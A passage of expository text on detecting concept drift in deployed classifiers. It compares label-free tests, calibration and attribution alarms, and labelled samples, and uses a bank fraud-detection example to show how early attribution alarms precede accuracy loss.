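None of the tests that work without labels can detect pure concept drift, and each also makes an assumption that the operator can't check at the time. Amoukou and colleagues assume that misleadingly difficult cases don't become more common, and Nguyen and colleagues assume that disagreement between models indicates error. A calibration alarm uses labels, so it needs no such assumption, but it also responds to errors in the probabilities that don't reduce accuracy. An attribution alarm needs no assumption to detect a change, but an operator who treats it as a warning is assuming that a loss of accuracy will follow.

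A small labelled sample can replace some of these assumptions with a measurement, but smaller losses of accuracy take more labels to confirm. With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, confirming a fall in accuracy from 80% to 65% takes about 50 random labels, and confirming a fall to 77% takes about 1,140. Only 27% of the alarms from the weekly monitor described earlier were real. If the bank checked each alarm with a sample large enough to achieve the same false-alarm and detection rates, 86% of the confirmed alarms would be real, but the bank would dismiss a fifth of the real alarms.

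Such a check measures present accuracy, so it can also lead the bank to dismiss an early alarm. When the fraudsters began hiding one sign of fraud, the attribution alarm went off in month 2, and accuracy was still 100% in month 7. Labels from month 2 would have shown no errors, and the harm tests, even if they worked perfectly, would not have raised an alarm until month 8. If the bank had ignored changes that hadn't yet reduced accuracy, it would have lost six months of warning.
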